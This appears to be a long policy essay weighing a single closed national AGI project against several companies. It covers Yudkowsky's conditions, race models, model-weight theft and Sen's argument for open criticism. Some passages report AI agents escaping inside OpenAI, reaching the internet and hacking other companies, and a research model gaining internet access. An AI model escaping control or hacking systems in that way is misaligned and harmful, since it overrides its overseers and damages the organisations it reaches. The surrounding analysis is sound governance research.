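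Three of Yudkowsky's conditions concern ability and motive. The project needs enough money, talent and computing power to lead less cautious competitors by at least a year, and a credible commitment to the common good. It also needs an "alignment mindset", meaning that everyone expects alignment to be terribly hard and that someone with a deep understanding of it has almost unlimited say over technical decisions. He thought this was the hardest condition to meet, and that in practice it meant trusting him or his colleague Nate Soares.

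The remaining conditions are trustworthy command, research closure and operational security. For command to be trustworthy, everyone in charge, up to the governing board, must understand how difficult and dangerous alignment is. The board must also let the technical leaders keep a way to erase the system, in case the board suddenly decides to release it to the world. *Two clarifications* adds that non-technical leaders must be unable to interfere if the technical leaders need to delete the code or abandon the project. This is hard to combine with national control, which gives a government the final say. In a government project that met Yudkowsky's condition, the President couldn't stop the scientists from destroying the system.

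Research closure is a project's ability to keep its ideas and code within a trusted group. In an adequate project, everyone agrees with the closure policy, and staff share information only with colleagues who need it. Classified programmes compartmentalize information in the same way, but they rely on secrecy law instead of consent and contracts.

Operational security is adequate if even a major government couldn't quietly steal the code without an unusual effort. Yudkowsky wanted every project member to pass screening like that for a security clearance, and he wanted the code kept in a guarded room on computers with no outside connection. A private organization could do all this in principle, but the flaws that Harris and Harris reported at OpenAI suggest that real companies have fallen far short of this.

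### Why a leak would be fatal

Yudkowsky expected that a project would have an AGI for at least a year before it could use the system safely, even for the one limited act that would end the danger. Removing the safeguards would take less work than making the system safe, so during that year anyone with the code could run it at full power and destroy the world.

The number of people with a copy of the code therefore matters a great deal. If several intelligence agencies had it, Yudkowsky thought, at least one government would probably get alignment wrong, and each would fear the others. If five governments each had an independent 10 percent chance of making that fatal mistake within a year, the chance that at least one would make it would be about 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). Leaked ideas could be almost as bad. Yudkowsky guessed that a careless team with the project's key insights could build a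 world-destroying system with a tenth of the labour.

If such a window exists, this is a strong argument for protecting code and methods. But secrecy can only preserve a lead, so a project whose rivals are two months behind can't use it to get the year it needs for safety work. Yudkowsky was also writing about code that a thief could use at once, whereas training a frontier system now takes many thousands of advanced chips, and running one widely also takes a great many. The need for chips would hold back a criminal gang much more than a large state.

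The argument for secrecy applies to code, designs and technical lessons, but not to a project's command, aims or safety results. The distinction isn't exact, since news that a powerful system exists would itself encourage rivals. People who share Yudkowsky's fears disagree about how far secrecy should go, and one of them, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, has changed his mind.

### Closure without a government

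Yudkowsky described what token, improving and adequate efforts would look like on each condition, and described an excellent effort for three of them. His grades show how little he trusted governments. He considered excellent security to be military-grade, but found it hard to see how an attempt to get it could avoid backfiring, because anyone with that kind of force would be hard to trust with command. On the common good, he wouldn't give even the lowest grade to a project that answered directly to Trump or Putin.

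He did favour voluntary centralization. On his scale of resources, an "excellent" project is a single effort that good people join because they think competing with it would be unwise. He ranked a global Manhattan Project above that, with vastly more computing power than anyone else and ten or more extra years to get alignment right, but labelled it "Unrealistic". He wrote that nobody should try to create such a project, because nobody could give it trustworthy command and the attempt would only produce a more dangerous competitor. If that competitor aligned its AI, he feared an outcome worse than extinction, given who would probably be in charge.

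*Six Dimensions* also counts against Aschenbrenner's proposal to merge the existing laboratories. Yudkowsky pointed out that if a well-closed project joins a leakier one, the combined project will leak as much as the worse of the two, because it now includes unscreened people.

Although Yudkowsky rejected governments, he still expected the people running the first such AI to hold a veto over every later use of AGI worldwide. None of the six conditions lets outsiders check whether those people are trustworthy, or remove them if they aren't. He relied on their understanding and moral humility, and was wary of leaving the matter to voters, who might deny rights to digital minds. Aschenbrenner can at least point to courts and a constitution as checks on power.

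### Critch's objections

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to the idea that an AI company should plan such an act. He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that somebody will probably build a fatal system if the world lets every other project continue after one group has built a safe one. But he denies that the first group should therefore shut the others down by force. He argues that a company will have systems with surprising abilities well before it has AGI, and that it can show them to influential outsiders who hadn't believed such things were possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

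Critch also thinks the intention to carry out a pivotal act would do damage years before anyone could act on it. A company that plans to attack its neighbours will find it hard to cooperate with them. As the company grows, its staff will begin to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. People who leave will talk about it, and competitors who hear that the company may one day invade their property will fear for their safety, so they will hurry and take more risks. If the company gets a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use it before anyone can intervene.

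He thinks humanity should have ways to shut down a runaway AI system, but that AI developers are the wrong people to plan them. This partly supports a national project, because a state has a better claim to use force than a company does. But a state known to be planning to end everyone else's AI research would frighten its rivals even more than a company would.

Yudkowsky answers that nothing gentler would work. He expects five other groups to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading group can, so restraint by the leaders only postpones the disaster. He also doesn't think a weak and safe AI could prevent it, because people could probably already do anything easy enough for a weak system, and a system that can do what people can't is powerful enough to be dangerous. Critch suggested that many institutions and states might together secure the world's computers and switch off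 rogue systems. Yudkowsky asked who would run this, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. He thought the proposal sounded less frightening than his own examples only because it was vaguer.

He is right that any scheme for stopping every dangerous project involves coercion. But his argument about weak acts is incomplete, because something may be impossible today because too few people want it rather than because nobody is clever enough to do it, and evidence can change what people want.

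The events of 2026 give Critch some support. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. MIRI reports that AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees have since called for a possible slowdown. But Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien write that OpenAI began to disclose the problem only at the end of July, and that the public learned in August that it was much worse than the first announcements had implied. Outsiders can't respond to evidence that a company keeps to itself. A project could keep its training methods secret without closing Critch's route, but hiding what its systems can do and have already done would close it.

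### The vulnerable world

Critch and Yudkowsky agree that somebody must be able to stop a dangerous project. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the general argument for such a power in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and inventions can't be undone. Humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons require scarce materials and large factories. Bostrom doubts that civilization would have survived in anything like its present form if anyone could have made one from common materials.

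Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world also has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. The general remedies he considers are much stronger preventive policing, probably with surveillance of nearly everyone, and effective global governance. He accepts that these could make tyranny easier to impose and harder to escape.

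If AI is a black ball, Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, his argument for central power is a serious one. But a single country is poorly placed to hold that power, since it can't police laboratories abroad unless it first dominates its rivals. The power Bostrom describes is also a power to watch and forbid, which works only if the enforcer can see dangerous projects. The enforcer doesn't need to hide its own conduct, and if it built the technology itself, it would be taking the risk it is supposed to prevent.

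### MIRI's position in 2025 and 2026

MIRI no longer expects a careful project to reach advanced AI first. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in the discussion below *Six Dimensions* that by 2022 Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed, and that they knew of no new direction promising enough to work on themselves. The institute began moving towards policy and public communication in 2023. In *The Problem*, Bensinger and colleagues (2025) say that the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods is human extinction, and that an aggressive enough policy response could still prevent it. This undermines the older case for a closed project, because a lead of a year or two is worth protecting only if the project can learn to align its system in that time.

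In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's Technical Governance Team compares a US national project with today's light regulation, a standoff in which rival states slow each other down by threatening sabotage, and an internationally agreed halt. The team favours the halt, preceded by an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. The paper gives the team's views, not those of the whole institute.

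| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Bad lock-in" means a lasting harmful order, such as a stable global dictatorship. By these ratings, a national project is better than light regulation only at preventing misuse, because fewer people could get hold of the systems. It is worse on war and lock-in, and no better on loss of control, since it would still be racing. The ratings are the team's judgements, without probabilities, so they are better evidence of how these specialists think than of how large the risks are.

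The team also lists seven ways in which a national project could fail: too small a lead, the spread of dangerous capabilities, war, technical limits, misalignment, a superintelligence that gives no decisive advantage, and a failure of governance such as an authoritarian takeover. Any one would defeat the project's purpose. If the seven were independent and the project had a 90 percent chance of avoiding each, it would have about a 48 percent chance of avoiding them all.

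The team notes that the national project might make a later halt easier, because there would be fewer developers to stop. The halt itself would be difficult to arrange, would delay the benefits of AI and might have to last for decades. Whoever controlled the world's computing power to enforce it could abuse that control, which is why the team gives even its preferred option only a middling rating for lock-in. The team doesn't reject centralization as such, and suggests that a single international project like CERN might cautiously resume the work one day. It also wants tight security for model weights and algorithmic secrets during a halt, since better methods would let people do dangerous work with less hardware. The case for closed research therefore remains, even though MIRI no longer hopes that a careful project will win the race.

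*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea into a detailed proposal. Countries would use legal bans and several kinds of verification to stop research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspections would have to detect any secret national project.

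The agreement would do what MIRI in 2017 expected would require a new technology developed with AGI. Scher and colleagues think it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, though advances in AI could make it less effective. In the version published in July 2026, they concede that the political will doesn't yet exist. MIRI has collected Chinese statements since 2017 that show an interest in governing AI internationally, but such statements are easy to make and don't establish whether China would admit inspectors. A national project needs the consent of only one government, which is an advantage if the others won't sign.

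## Theft and racing: whether one closed project is safer than several

If other governments won't sign a treaty, the United States has to choose between one national project and several companies under some kind of regulation. The case for one project then depends on the claim that several would cause a catastrophe through leaks or racing. These two risks should be assessed separately, because a merger could make theft harder and still speed up the race with China.

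### How well the leading companies guard their models

The usual measure of security is a set of five levels from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND. Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing a password or bribing an employee to an armed break-in, and sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources. Each level is the security a developer would need to withstand the corresponding class of attacker.

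An average technology company is at about level 1. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. Level 4 is meant to stop a capable state's ordinary operations, and level 5 is meant to stop the strongest states' top-priority operations. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn level 5 into detailed requirements, defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" such operations, which is less than a guarantee.

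A determined foreign intelligence service could probably steal from either OpenAI or Anthropic today. Both companies are at or just below level 3, according to security reviews that the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarizes the findings and Anthropic's reply that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact rating, but in its own risk report in August, Anthropic put sophisticated insiders, and states using previously unknown software flaws, "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer meets that standard.

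Some intruders need much less skill. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorized group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day of its limited release. Reaching a model is less serious than copying its weights. The companies are trying to catch up on security, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

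A company can watch for anyone moving the terabytes that a large model's weights take up, but it can't detect the theft of algorithmic secrets that way. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, propose five security levels for these secrets too. The top two, meant for defending against state attackers, could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and communication. They think some of this might need government help and years of preparation. That supports Aschenbrenner's argument that the state is needed, but the same measures would restrict the ordinary exchange of ideas that makes research fast.

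A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, a developer collects a model's answers and trains another model on them. American security agencies say that companies based in China do this to the leading American models, as Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. A project that sold nothing to the public would be nearly immune to distillation. This is a real advantage of closure, but it has a serious drawback, because nobody outside the project could use the model for anything else either.

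### What merging would do to the risk of theft

Suppose, using invented numbers, that four companies each face an independent 20 percent chance that a foreign state steals their weights over the same period. The chance that all four stay safe is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, so the chance of at least one theft is about 59 percent. One merged project would be safer only if its own risk were below 59 percent. That looks like an easy test, since 59 percent is almost three times the risk each company faces.

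The calculation assumes that spies won't change their plans after the merger, but they probably will. A foreign state that had planned one operation against each of the four companies can now direct all four at the same target. RAND's estimates are for a single operation, and RAND notes that many attempts raise the chance that one of them works. The table treats each operation as an independent attempt.

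| Situation | Chance per operation | Operations | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies, one operation against each | 20% | 4 | 59% |
| One project, no better guarded, all four operations against it | 20% | 4 | 59% |
| One project, twice as hard to rob | 10% | 4 | 34% |
| One project, twice as hard to rob, twice the total effort against it | 10% | 8 | 57% |
| Four companies with government help, one operation against each | 5% | 4 | 19% |

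Merging the projects gains nothing unless security improves. Better security helps a lot, unless the project looks so important that the foreign state doubles its effort, which almost cancels the gain. The last row matters most for the argument that one project is necessary, because a government that can protect one project can probably give four some protection. The merged project should then be compared with 19 percent instead of 59.

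It is also doubtful that the companies' risks are independent, because they buy chips, software and cloud services from some of the same suppliers, and one flaw could expose them all. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of such a shared flaw, and that each company's total risk is still 20 percent. The chance of at least one theft falls to about 44 percent, because the thefts tend to happen together. If a theft from one company always meant a theft from all of them, the chance would be 20 percent, and a single project would be safer only if its own risk were lower than that.

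The example also assumes that one theft is as bad as four and that every company's model is equally valuable. The first assumption is reasonable if a single stolen superintelligence is enough to cause a catastrophe. The second understates the risk of merging, because a thief who robbed one of four companies might get only the second-best model, while a thief who robbed the merged project would get the best model and perhaps every company's methods too.

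Forethought's analysis of whether the West should have one AGI project, by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, reaches a similar conclusion without numbers. They expect a single project to be harder to steal from but a more tempting target. Opportunities for theft, they add, depend partly on how many people and buildings a project has, so a very large merged project might offer more than several small ones. They think centralization is more likely to keep model weights from terrorists and minor states than from China, which has the skill to break into a well-guarded project and would have more reason to try.

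In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, doubt that any American project could keep out a superpower. They think closing every route to espionage could take years. Like the specialists in the Gladstone study, they also think it would drive away foreign-born researchers. They would settle for security that stops well-funded terrorists and employees who want to release the weights on principle. Several companies could reach that standard without merging.

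### What Soviet spies got from the Manhattan Project

Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its fences, vetting and strict limits on what each worker could know. Katzke and Futerman (2024) cite the leak in *The Manhattan Trap* as evidence that perfect security is impossible. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom Britain had cleared and sent to Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, separately passed on information about it. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. The secrecy had kept the project from Truman while he was vice president, but not from Moscow.

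The Soviet theft of the bomb design shows that a closed government project can't count on keeping its lead. Centralization may not have made things worse, since four separate bomb projects might have leaked even more. An AI project would have less room for security failures, because a thief with a model's weights could use the model without the four years and enormous factories the Soviet Union needed to make its own bomb, even with the design.

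### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best formal argument for having few projects and for keeping them ignorant of one another. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

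A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. The cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous, but that costs the team something only if it would have won anyway, which happens 1/n of the time. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

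se/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(en).

If the result is above 1, the team takes every precaution. More teams make the race more dangerous because each one is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory unsafe. Enmity also increases the danger, as does a small μ, which means that skill matters little compared with cutting corners.

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, because it probably can't win otherwise. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest always wins, but it cuts its safety until competing is no longer worthwhile for the runner-up. Its safety level then equals its lead divided by the enmity, e. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. The next table applies the formulas to maximum enmity and μ = 3.

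| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 40% |
| Only its own capability | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 30% | 54% |

Going from five teams to two reduces the risk in every row, which is the formal case for centralization. The formal case for secrecy is that the risk rises from each row to the next. But secrecy can't produce the safest row, because each project still knows its own abilities. At best, it moves the teams from the bottom row to the middle one. In this example, that halves the risk with two teams and barely changes it with five.

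The results also have exceptions. If μ is 10, so that skill matters far more than cutting corners, and each team knows only its own capability, five teams are slightly safer than two (0.5 percent risk against 1.3 percent), because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Openness can be safer too. With enmity at half its maximum and μ = 0.5, two teams run a 67 percent risk if they know each other's capability and 78 percent if they don't. Armstrong and his co-authors add in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust-building, which makes agreements harder to reach.

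The model assumes that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* relaxes this assumption. Teams that learn about their rivals may discover that they are close and start cutting corners, or that they are far apart and feel less pressure to do so. Public knowledge makes the race more dangerous only when the race is very decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory much more likely. Whether the AI race is decisive depends on how sudden an intelligence explosion would be. Someone who accepts Aschenbrenner's picture, in which a few months' lead could decide a war, therefore has much more reason to worry about such knowledge than someone who expects slower progress.

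The model's most important omission is honest error. A team can always choose s = 1 and be safe, so a disaster happens only when someone has knowingly cut corners. A single team with no rivals has no reason to do that, so the model makes it perfectly safe by assumption. In practice, nobody knows how to reach s = 1 for a superintelligence, and a project could wrongly believe it had. A classified project would also hide more than the model covers. The model includes only information about how capable each team is, and doesn't address whether teams should hide their accidents or test results from each other or from the public.

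### Whether rivals can see each other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a different kind of knowledge, that of whether a rival has stopped. Two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good, and every further step risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm wants to continue as long as the percentage gain in its profits exceeds the added risk of disaster. For example, it would continue if another month of work added 3 percent to all future profits and carried a 1 percent chance of losing them all.

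Once the risk is larger than the gain, each firm would rather stop if the other does too. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that point. If the news arrives slowly enough, both may keep racing forever, which makes disaster certain in the model. Better visibility doesn't always help, because each firm also loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. If the firms trust each other too little, they keep racing until disaster occurs.

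This changes what the race model implies for secrecy. A project may calm its rivals by hiding how close it is to them, but if it also hides that it has stopped, they lose their reason to stop. Ordinary classification would hide both. A government that wanted to hide only its position in the race would have to arrange for foreigners to verify its pauses, which would be strange for a secret project but not impossible.

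There is a little evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and higher immediate rewards, but added to a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players chose it partly because of their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, not just because they liked risk. The experiment supports the general worry about racing, but its risk fell on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster would fall on everyone. It is a weak guide to what heads of government would do.

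### One Western project or several

Hadshar and Davidson argue that a single project would clearly reduce racing among Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete. They expect the benefit to be smaller than it looks, because regulation could also slow down several separate companies, and because a merger would end the kinds of competition that improve safety. Rivals examine each other's systems for faults, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to sell safer products when customers can tell the difference.

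The size of the American lead matters most for racing with China. Hadshar and Davidson point out that an American project that moves faster now may race less later, because a bigger lead gives it more time to pause. Suppose the United States is on course to reach a dangerous threshold in month 24 and China in month 30. The United States can then pause for six months without losing the lead. If merging its companies' computing power gets it there in month 20, it can pause for ten months.

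This works only if China doesn't react. If an American merger leads China to merge its own projects and arrive in month 25, the pause shrinks to five months. The total time for safety work also falls from 30 months to 25, because it depends only on when China arrives. If China doesn't react, the merger adds no time before China's arrival, but it moves four months of that time to a stage when researchers can study the dangerous systems directly, which could still be valuable.

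The merger might not speed up American work. Hadshar and Davidson expect more bureaucracy and perhaps less innovation, and they think China might try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. They also doubt that the project would use its lead for safety. If politicians had created the project to beat China, they would find it hard to order a pause at the crucial time, even with a large lead. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, whose argument for the lead depends on someone being willing to use some of it that way.

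They conclude that nobody should be confident that centralization would be good. Their best guess is that it would be bad, mostly because it concentrates power and so makes a coup more likely. They acknowledge two beliefs that, if wrong, could change their minds. The first is that the chance of disaster from misaligned AI is below 10 percent, which is lower than many people in the field put it. Someone who thought it much higher might accept a good deal of concentrated power to reduce it. The second is that a government can secure or regulate several companies well.

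They think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement is larger than the difference between one project and several. In one of their designs, a central project does only the initial training and safety testing, then shares models nearly as good as its best with competing companies, which adapt and sell them. Another keeps several projects but requires a central body's approval before anyone trains a much more capable system. Both designs give a single authority control over the dangerous step but not over the whole industry, so they are counterexamples to the claim that several projects must race or leak "whatever rules bound them". However, nobody has tried either design, and a government that couldn't regulate companies well might not run these well either.

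### What a national bid could provoke

Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for building a national superintelligence project are also reasons to fear the result. They grant two assumptions made by people who favor racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and understand this. On those assumptions, China would have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeded, because it would face the loss of its nuclear deterrent. A small strike or a cyberattack might look less dangerous than waiting.

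On these assumptions, better security creates a problem of its own. If China can steal the project's work, it will keep up and the lead will disappear. If it can't, it has more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways out:

- China might not realize what is at stake, but then the United States has no reason to race.
- The project might stay hidden, but its power use, supply chains and staff would probably give it away. (The specialists whom Harris and Harris interviewed made the same point about energy.)
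- China might expect to win, but then the race is close and the project has no time to spare for safety.

They also dispute the common view that rivals are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. They call it a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. With payoffs like the ones they use, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks the other will hold back with probability q expects 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so holding back is better if q is above one ninth, or about 11 percent.

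The result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff is 9 instead of 2, a country needs to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If the payoff is above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and racing is always the better choice. Much of the disagreement with Aschenbrenner is therefore about what a lone victory would be worth after allowing for war, loss of control and the damage to American democracy. Katzke and Futerman's own example shows why even a government that fears losing control might race. If the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't, building is the smaller risk. Inspections would change that choice only if they reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 percent.

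They think inspections could detect a superintelligence project because it would look very different from civilian AI. That is optimistic, since the companies now at the frontier also serve ordinary customers, and their data centres look much the same from outside whichever work they are doing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma and argues that an American race makes a Chinese one more likely.

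Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree that a national project would be provocative, but they rely more on threats than on trust. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, if any state tries to gain lasting dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They could start by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, launch open cyberattacks and finally strike data centres. The three think it is far easier to sabotage such a project than to protect it. Putting the data centres deep underground would make construction take three to five times as long, and an enemy could sabotage them during construction.

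They think this deterrence already exists and that an American Manhattan Project would test it. A compound in the desert would be visible to satellites. It would also be vulnerable to a single attack, as Katzke and Futerman say of centralized development. A group of companies with data centres in many places would be harder to destroy, and each company would look less like a bid for world power.

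Deterrence by sabotage has serious weaknesses as a plan for safety. Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognize a launch, but nobody has agreed on what counts as a bid for AI dominance. A country might strike too late because software progress is hard to see from outside, or too early because of a rumour. Destroying a data centre also leaves copies of the weights and the researchers' knowledge intact. These weaknesses are reasons to take seriously the view of MIRI's governance team that such a standoff carries a high risk of war. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the arrangement needs upkeep, and propose clear warnings about each step of escalation and inspections to distinguish ordinary data centres from threatening ones. These safeguards depend on rivals being able to see what a project is doing, so secrecy would weaken them.

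American companies can alarm China without any national project. In September 2026 the head of China's Ministry of State Security, Chen Yixin, cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, as Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. He didn't say either had been used against China. Merging the companies under government command would make the threat look more deliberate, and perhaps much more urgent, but keeping them separate would not remove it.

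### Whether private companies can slow down

Supporters of a national project often say that competing companies can't slow down even when they want to, and the companies' leaders say something similar. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined in, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

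Since then, two companies have slowed down without one. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains frontier models without live internet access. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

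So competition doesn't make every pause impossible, and Anthropic's delay is the stronger evidence of the two because no accident forced it. But neither pause was long, and a short one may achieve very little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, at most about a fourteenth of the six weeks. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and its decision doesn't bind anyone else. The estimate comes from a model and could be well off, but even if the true figure were five times as large, it would be far short of the year or more that Yudkowsky thought a careful project would need.

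The 2026 pauses therefore do not refute the serious form of the claim, because no company has shown that it would stop for many months while a close rival kept going. A longer pause probably needs a rule that applies to all the companies at once, and the American government could impose one at home without merging them. China would still have to decide for itself whether to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their pauses, so people in Beijing could read about them and decide whether to believe them. If a classified project stopped for six weeks, China would have no reliable way of knowing unless the project let inspectors in.

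## Sen's argument that open criticism prevents disasters

A classified project would hide its work from American voters as well as from Beijing. Anyone who recommends one must assume that people inside it can find and correct its errors without public criticism. The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known argument against such assumptions, though his subject was famine. Sen, who had seen the Bengal famine of 1943 as a child, came to think that a free press and contested elections prevent such disasters, because rulers learn from the press what is going wrong and voters punish those who do nothing about it.

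### The Lee thesis and Sen's reply

Sen was answering the Lee thesis, named after Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister from 1959 to 1990. According to the thesis, poor countries must put order and growth before political liberty, because authoritarian governments produce faster growth. The argument for a secret AI project is similar, in that citizens would give up scrutiny for a while in return for safety.

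In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), Sen accepts that Singapore, South Korea and post-reform China grew faster than India, Jamaica and Costa Rica, but objects that these examples are very selective. Botswana, a democracy, had the best growth record in Africa. Cross-country studies range from showing a weakly negative link between political rights and growth to showing a strongly positive one, and Sen thinks there may well be no clear relation.

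Sen also asks what caused East Asia's growth. Economists broadly agree on a list of helpful policies that includes open competition, schooling, land reform and export incentives, and he thinks a democracy could have adopted all of them. Similarly, the Manhattan Project had enormous funds and brilliant staff as well as strict secrecy, so we can't tell from its success how much the secrecy contributed.

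Sen argues that political liberty has three kinds of value. It has intrinsic value because taking part in public life is part of living well, so people lose something when a government shuts them out, even if it governs competently. It has instrumental or protective value because people who can vote, protest and publish can make a government attend to their needs. It has constructive value because people work out what they need and care about partly by arguing with each other. His example is the Indian state of Kerala, where the fertility rate fell to 1.7, below China's 1.9, without coercion. He credits the change mainly to new values that grew out of public discussion.

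### Information and incentive

The protection works in two ways. A free press informs rulers who may not know that people in a district are going hungry. Rulers who do know may still do nothing, since they never go hungry themselves, but criticism and elections give them a reason to act.

Votes alone would give a government only a weak incentive to prevent famine. Hamilton explains in *Amartya Sen said no democracy, with a free press, has ever had major famines* that a famine normally affects much less than 10 percent of a population. The victims could therefore rarely vote out a government by themselves. A famine threatens the government politically when reports of it anger the rest of the population.

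Besley and Burgess, in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, turn this into a small model. A fraction β of vulnerable citizens needs help. Those in need find out with probability p whether a politician has made an effort, partly by seeing it for themselves. The others can learn of it only from the media, with a lower probability q. The share of vulnerable citizens who find out is

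s = βp + (1 − β)q,

and all of them vote for a politician who has helped. Suppose that 10 percent are in need and that p is 0.8. If q is 0.2, then 26 percent find out. If more newspapers raise q to 0.6, the share rises to 62 percent, even though the victims know no more than before. Most of the political reward for helping comes from people who didn't need help.

Some politicians in the model always help and some never do. Besley and Burgess are mainly interested in opportunists, who help if it improves their chances of re-election. Opportunists make no effort if they are certain to win or certain to lose. The model assumes that politicians already know about the disaster, so it covers the incentive half of Sen's mechanism but leaves out rulers who are unaware of the disaster.

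### What officials knew in Bengal

The Bengal famine killed about 3 million people, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025). Britain still ruled India, and Japan had just taken Burma, which supplied some of Bengal's rice. *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'* (Ó Gráda, 2010) traces what officials knew and when. In early December 1942 the Food Department in Delhi warned London of a crisis. In February 1943 a Bengal minister put the province's rice production at 6.9 million tons and its needs at 9.3 million, a shortfall of about a quarter. By March a few officials were predicting famine.

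Officials maintained that Bengal had enough rice and that hoarders were holding it back. Henry Braund, the regional commissioner for food supplies, later conceded that he and most other officials had at first dismissed the crisis as panic and hoarding. In early July Bengal's supplies minister, H.S. Suhrawardy, told a conference in Delhi that a very great famine had begun. Delegates from other provinces ignored him and applauded the suggestion that people were starving only because of hoarding.

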